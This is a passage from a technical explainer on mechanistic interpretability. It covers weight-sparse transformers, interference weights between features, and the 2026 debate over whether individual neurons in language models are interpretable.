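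The six parts carry sensible information, namely that the subject is female and that a pronoun is likely after "lost". They were also among the most influential of the 150. A small circuit can therefore describe part of a mechanism correctly but omit most of what makes it work, including whatever suppresses competing answers.

Requiring complete resistance to the adversary would also be a mistake, because an adversary with enough freedom can combine the random noise from many unused parts and break even a correct explanation. The commenter's group limits this by making the adversary choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. Braun and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much resistance to require.

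Their model was dense and their parts were not individual nodes, so we can't infer from the increase from 6 to 150 how large the circuits of weight-sparse models would become under adversarial pruning. If it enlarged sparse and dense circuits by the same factor, the 16-fold advantage would remain, though both would be much harder to read. Other methods can also produce unfaithful circuits. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that in a toy model with a known mechanism, transcoders that write to several layers can replace a chain of steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

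### Describing when one weight matters

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study single weights without choosing a task. To find the inputs on which a nonzero weight from an MLP layer matters, they set it to zero, run the model on ordinary text, and find the positions where its predictions change most. They give a language model these positions with eight tokens of context on each side, and it writes up to 100 candidate descriptions, each a short Python function that returns true or false at every position. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, the chosen description is that the current token is "import" or "from".

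To score a description $f$, they remove the weight everywhere except where $f$ is true, and then everywhere except where $f$ is false. Let $\mathrm{CE}_0$ be the original model's loss and $\Delta\mathrm{CE}$ the increase when the weight is missing everywhere. Let $\mathrm{CE}_f$ be the loss when the weight is present only where $f$ is true, and $\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}$ the loss when it is present only where $f$ is false. Then

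$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}},\qquad \text{inverse}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_{\neg f}-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\Delta\mathrm{CE}} .$$

A good description has high recovery and a low inverse. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004. If restoring it where $f$ is true leaves the loss 0.00004 above its original value, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves the loss 0.00034 above its original value, the inverse is 0.15. The score is the smaller of recovery and 1 minus the inverse, which is 0.85 here. A weight passes if its best description scores at least 0.75.

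Coverage is the share of positions where the description is true, and it may not exceed 50%. This limit matters more than the inverse. Without it, a description that is true everywhere would get a perfect score, because its recovery is 1 and its inverse is 0. Recovery and inverse also tend to carry the same information. In the examples that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim print, they add up to about 1, such as 79% and 19%, or 34% and 65%. A description that picks positions at random scores about as much as its coverage, so the limit keeps its expected score to about 0.5 at most. The limit is still generous, because a description can pass while being true at far more positions than the weight affects.

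### Three different percentages

The results depend strongly on how one tests the descriptions. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose descriptions passed on the text used to write them, on one new piece of text, and under a stricter "robust" test. For the robust test, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored each description on ten new pieces of text and required an average score of at least 0.75 that was also clearly distinguishable from noise.

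| Model | Same text | One new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. A conference listing for the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the middle column. The robust rates are the safest to use. In Pythia, about half of the variation in scores between weights came from the choice of text, compared with 10–15% in the sparse models.

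Drori's two models give the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. About 98% of the sparse model's weights are zero, so the dense model has about 5,000 nonzero weights for every 100 in the sparse one. At the robust rates, about 90 of the sparse model's 100 weights and 4,925 of the dense model's 5,000 have no adequate description. The sparse model is therefore much closer to being fully described, mainly because it has far fewer weights to describe. The study didn't vary activation sparsity separately, so we can't tell from it whether sparse activations contributed to the sparse model's higher rate of adequately described weights.

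Weights in dense models also tend to have smaller effects, which are harder to measure. This can't explain the whole difference, since the sparse models did better even among weights with effects of similar size.

### The weights without a description

About 85% of the nonzero weights in Gao and colleagues' model failed the robust test. Some affect the loss too little to determine when they matter. But even among the sparse models' most influential weights, only about a quarter passed, so small effects don't explain all the failures.

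The descriptions are also very simple. Most check a single token, and few look more than two or three tokens away. One weight in the string-closing circuit makes the model less likely to predict a closing quote too early. When descriptions could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because the same quote mark can open or close a string. When they could look back up to eight tokens, the best scored 0.83. Other weights whose descriptions failed may also need longer context, or concepts such as "this phrase refers to a person" that are hard to write as a short function. The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

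The robust rates are therefore closer to a lower bound on the share of weights with a simple description than to an estimate of it. Still, on current evidence, most of the nonzero weights in these models are unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters have explanations if the zeros are counted, but in a model with 99% zeros that would be true even if none of the nonzero weights could be described.

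A description also covers only when a weight matters, but the weight's sign and its neuron can help show what it does. One neuron in Drori's sparse model appears to detect verbs of speech such as "said" and "whispered". Of its 86 incoming weights, 66 had effects too small to measure. Among the other 20, six respond to verbs of speech and raise the neuron's activation, three respond to verbs such as "thought" and "believed" and lower it, and seven respond to punctuation. Some of these descriptions fall well short of the passing score, but the negative weights show how the model separates speech from thought, which a list of the neuron's strongest activations wouldn't reveal.

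## Removing connections between learned features

A weight-sparse transformer is trained to have few connections. For an ordinary dense model, one could instead calculate all the connections between its features and delete those that do nothing useful. There may be many of these, because features that share a narrow residual stream acquire connections whether or not they are useful. Researchers call the useless and harmful ones interference weights.

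### Interference in a toy model

The toy model of superposition shows how interference weights arise. It compresses features with $W$ and recovers them with $W^\top$, so the virtual weights from the original features to the recovered ones are $U=W^\top W$. The model only has to copy each feature, so ideally $U$ would be the identity matrix. In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, it is

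$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The six entries of $-\tfrac12$ are interference weights. When two features are both on, these weights reduce each to half strength. If the first two features are on, deleting the weight from the second to the first would restore the first to full strength and cut the squared error from 0.5 to 0.25.

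Olah and colleagues studied a larger version, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a virtual weight and its ideal value, which is roughly what training would give if it could set every virtual weight freely. The second is based on how the loss changes when that virtual weight alone is deleted. When they trained two models from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one model were unrelated to those in the other.

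In that toy model, the useful weights are easy to pick out because they are large. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder toy model, in which 128 features represented in 16 dimensions have to compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(Ax+v)$ for a random, mostly zero matrix $A$. In this model, the useful weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. Measuring the loss for every weight would take far too much computation in a large model, so they tried substitutes that need less, such as a weight's average effect on its target. These looked more promising for finding the most important weights than for finding every useful one.

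They describe the note as very preliminary and are not sure that interference weights can be ignored when checking a model's safety. These connections are real, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model.

### Rewriting a small transformer as 331 million weights

A year later, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer trained on real text and code. The model has 256 residual stream channels and 2.9 million parameters. They left out normalisation so that every direct path through the model would be a fixed product of matrices. They used a transcoder with 4,096 latents in place of the MLP.

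They then multiplied together the matrices along each path. The inputs are 4,096 possible tokens and 1,024 possible positions, 5,120 in all, and the outputs are the scores (logits) of the same 4,096 tokens.

| Connections | Dimensions | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Current token or position to output | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Current token or position to latent | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
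| Latent to output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Attended token or position to output | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Attended token or position to latent | 4 heads × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Pairs that determine where attention looks | 4 heads × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the original count. Training could not set these weights independently. For example, all 16.8 million direct weights from current tokens to outputs come from two tables that together contain about 2.1 million numbers.

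The rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original, but only because it includes a correction for the transcoder's error on each token. This correction comes from the original MLP and isn't one of the 331 million weights, so understanding all of those weights would still leave the model partly unexplained.

### A connection that is never right

In one example, the model has read "ACETYLCHOLINE" up to the token "IN" and should predict "E". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output raises the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Turner and colleagues used two measures to show that this connection is interference.

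A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions. Let $a$ be the vector of amounts the weight adds to the output scores, and $p$ the predicted probabilities. Then

$$\text{effectiveness}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where the average runs over text. This approximates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. The formula has a variance in it because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a weight $w$ affects only the score of token $j$, and its source has activation $s$, the formula becomes

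$$\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

For example, suppose the source token occurs at 1 in 1,000 positions. A weight of 2 to an output with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of $2\times10^{-9}$, while a weight of 1 to an output with a probability of 30% has an effectiveness of about $10^{-4}$. The smaller weight is therefore about 50,000 times more effective.

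Effectiveness doesn't distinguish good changes from bad ones. Helpfulness does, because it is the average rise in the model's loss when one removes the weight. For a weight to a single output, the change in loss at one position is

$$\Delta\ell=\log\!\big(1-p_j(1-e^{-sw})\big)+\begin{cases}sw&\text{if }j\text{ is the correct next token}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For a positive weight, the first term is negative because removing the weight frees some probability for other tokens. The second term offsets this only when $j$ is the correct token. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so removing the connection can only lower the training loss.

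The connection lowers the loss very little, though, because other paths through the model push the score of "utions" down. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "T" came first and "E" second.

### Why size is a poor guide

The median size of the direct weights from "IN" is about a third of the largest. Squaring the sizes makes this a roughly ninefold difference, but the median effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. All these weights have the same source, so the rest of the difference comes from how plausible each output is after "IN". That plausibility depends on the text and can't be determined from the matrices alone.

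Sometimes the largest weights are the useful ones. For example, one latent responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights raise the scores of Chinese punctuation and of the bytes that begin Chinese characters. Another responds to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights connect it to Arabic-script tokens. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moved the Arabic-script ones down the list, though some harmful weights stayed near the top.

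In a third case, a latent activates strongly at line breaks in lists of code declarations. It depends on input from attention that indicates the text is code, and strong negative weights from other whitespace tokens keep it from activating on those tokens. The weight from the line-break token itself is small. The largest positive weights come from the token's position in the text, but each position also affects the latent through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. A reader who looked only at the largest positive weights would wrongly conclude that the latent tracks position.

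Effectiveness is a better guide to whether a weight is helpful, mainly among the most effective weights. Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 weights across all six groups, sampling the most effective ones more densely. Within each group, the most effective weight was helpful, and at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, helpful and harmful weights were mixed.

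### What pruning leaves behind

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on new text. The unpruned model has a loss of 3.38 nats per token.

| Removed | Weights left | Compared with the original 2.9 million | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 63 times | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 34 times | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 17 times | 0.07 (under 0.1) |

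Removing the smallest weights instead did far more damage. But even pruning by effectiveness made the model's predictions much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is close to the original number of parameters. Pruning can therefore remove many unimportant connections, but it still leaves tens of millions to explain in a one-layer model.

A better ranking might not help much. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which would be about 158 million weights in the whole model. Many of these help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take only 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%, or about 45 million. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. Finding the right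 8 million would also require measuring the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of compute even for this tiny model.

Turner and colleagues mainly blame the basis, the set of units between which they counted connections. A simple rule can need a huge number of weights in the wrong basis. Suppose 1,000 tokens end a word and 1,000 others begin one. Connecting every ending to every beginning needs a million weights. With one intermediate unit that stands for "a new word starts here", the same rule needs 2,000. Their transcoder also had some polysemantic latents, and the four attention heads probably mix several functions, so better units might allow much sparser connections. Jacobian SAEs are trained with a penalty on the connections between latents, which is meant to find such units.

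Deleting virtual weights also doesn't simplify the transformer itself. Each one is a product of matrices that many other virtual weights share, so no edit to the original parameters removes just that one.

### Do neurons need replacing at all?

Turner and colleagues used a transcoder because they assumed the MLP's own neurons were polysemantic. Several studies in 2026 questioned this assumption. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons.

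In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with a famous neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

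Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer, but after these changes he judged 99–100% of them easily interpretable. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly legible. Smaller networks had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for cars in general where a larger network has several for different kinds. Under superposition, one would instead expect a smaller network to pack more unrelated things into each neuron. The ratings come from what Cammarata calls an informal essay.

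For language models, Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Each neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. He says these numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations and on what counts as one job.

Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on what counts as a single feature. One neuron first detected "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and thinks most apparent polysemanticity arises this way. The history explains how the meanings came to share a neuron, but someone who sees only the finished network still has to work out which meaning is active. A long enough chain of associations can also connect almost any two concepts.

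Other researchers were more sceptical. In the same news summary, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken his claims too far and that researchers still don't know how much combinations of neurons matter.

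### Testing neurons in one large model

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations in the selected experts to zero on each token raised the loss by only 2.9%. Goodfire also traced what causes each neuron to activate and what its output does, and grouped these causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or a dominant one, but some were polysemantic.

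AI agents then ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, a model used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values into the network repaired 73% of the repairable damage from silencing the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

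The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is easy to tell apart from text on a neuron's topic. A description that is too broad, like "stop" for the "don't stop" latent, would do well on this test. Errors also matter more for neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron is active in 1% of passages and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, only 16% of the passages it flags will activate the neuron. The simulation result is stronger evidence, since it measures the effect on the model's predictions.

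Two replies on the forum LessWrong raised other limits. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked whether the findings hold beyond the kinds of prompts Goodfire studied. This matters for safety because interpretability is partly meant to predict how models behave in untested situations.

The other reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured sparsity in 23 open models by finding how many of the strongest neurons must be kept on each token to hold the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Within a family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models, by factors of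 1.4 to 6.1.

Part of this increase may come from the test itself, because larger models have a lower loss and 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. A model can also use many neurons that are each easy to interpret. Still, the figures show that Goodfire's result for one mixture-of-experts model doesn't carry over directly to dense models.

For Goodfire's model, the 7.8% of neurons remaining after pruning doesn't include a "shared expert", which is active on every token and which Tigges and colleagues didn't prune. With those neurons included, the share was about 18%, though inneratom-ai reduced it to 12% by ranking all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked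 almost as selective. Nobody has reported this check for Goodfire's model.

### Reading a neuron by its output

A neuron can activate on unrelated inputs and still have one clear effect, because it always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpreted neurons by what they add as well as by what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B raises the probability of "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description based on the neuron's activations didn't mention "John".

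Shone and Dunlap, working at Anthropic, found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes neurons in different layers easier to compare. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

This solves only part of the original problem with polysemantic neurons. The "John" neuron has a simple output, but an explanation of when it is active still has to include both passwords and the Bible. A description of a circuit has to cover the neuron's inputs as well as its output, since the inputs determine which earlier units it depends on.

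*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen by their activations and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The chosen neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. However, a neuron can work as a detector or a steering vector without anyone understanding the circuit around it.

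### Neurons against transcoders

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoder latents in Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the strongest neurons in each layer's MLP. This worked badly until they trained a linear correction of each layer's output, after which the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. The neurons still reconstructed the MLP's output much less accurately than the transcoders did. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without mattering much to the model's behaviour.

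Latents that matched a neuron were also far more reproducible. In a transcoder with about 32,000 latents, around 94% of those that matched a neuron reappeared under a different random seed, compared with roughly 9% of the rest.

But transcoders captured specific concepts that no neuron did. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that best detected it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent's strongest activation was on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while the neuron's almost never was. In the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons was 20.1%. So neurons may be good units for broad concepts in late layers but not for specific phrases.

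Interference weights would remain a problem even if every neuron were perfectly readable. The connection from "IN" to "utions" links two tokens, which anyone can read, and involves no transcoder. It exists because thousands of tokens share 256 channels. Neurons in a dense model share the residual stream in the same way, so nearly every neuron has a nonzero virtual weight to nearly every neuron in later layers. The 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on one token form about 40 billion pairs. Even with every neuron named, someone would still have to find out which of those connections matter.
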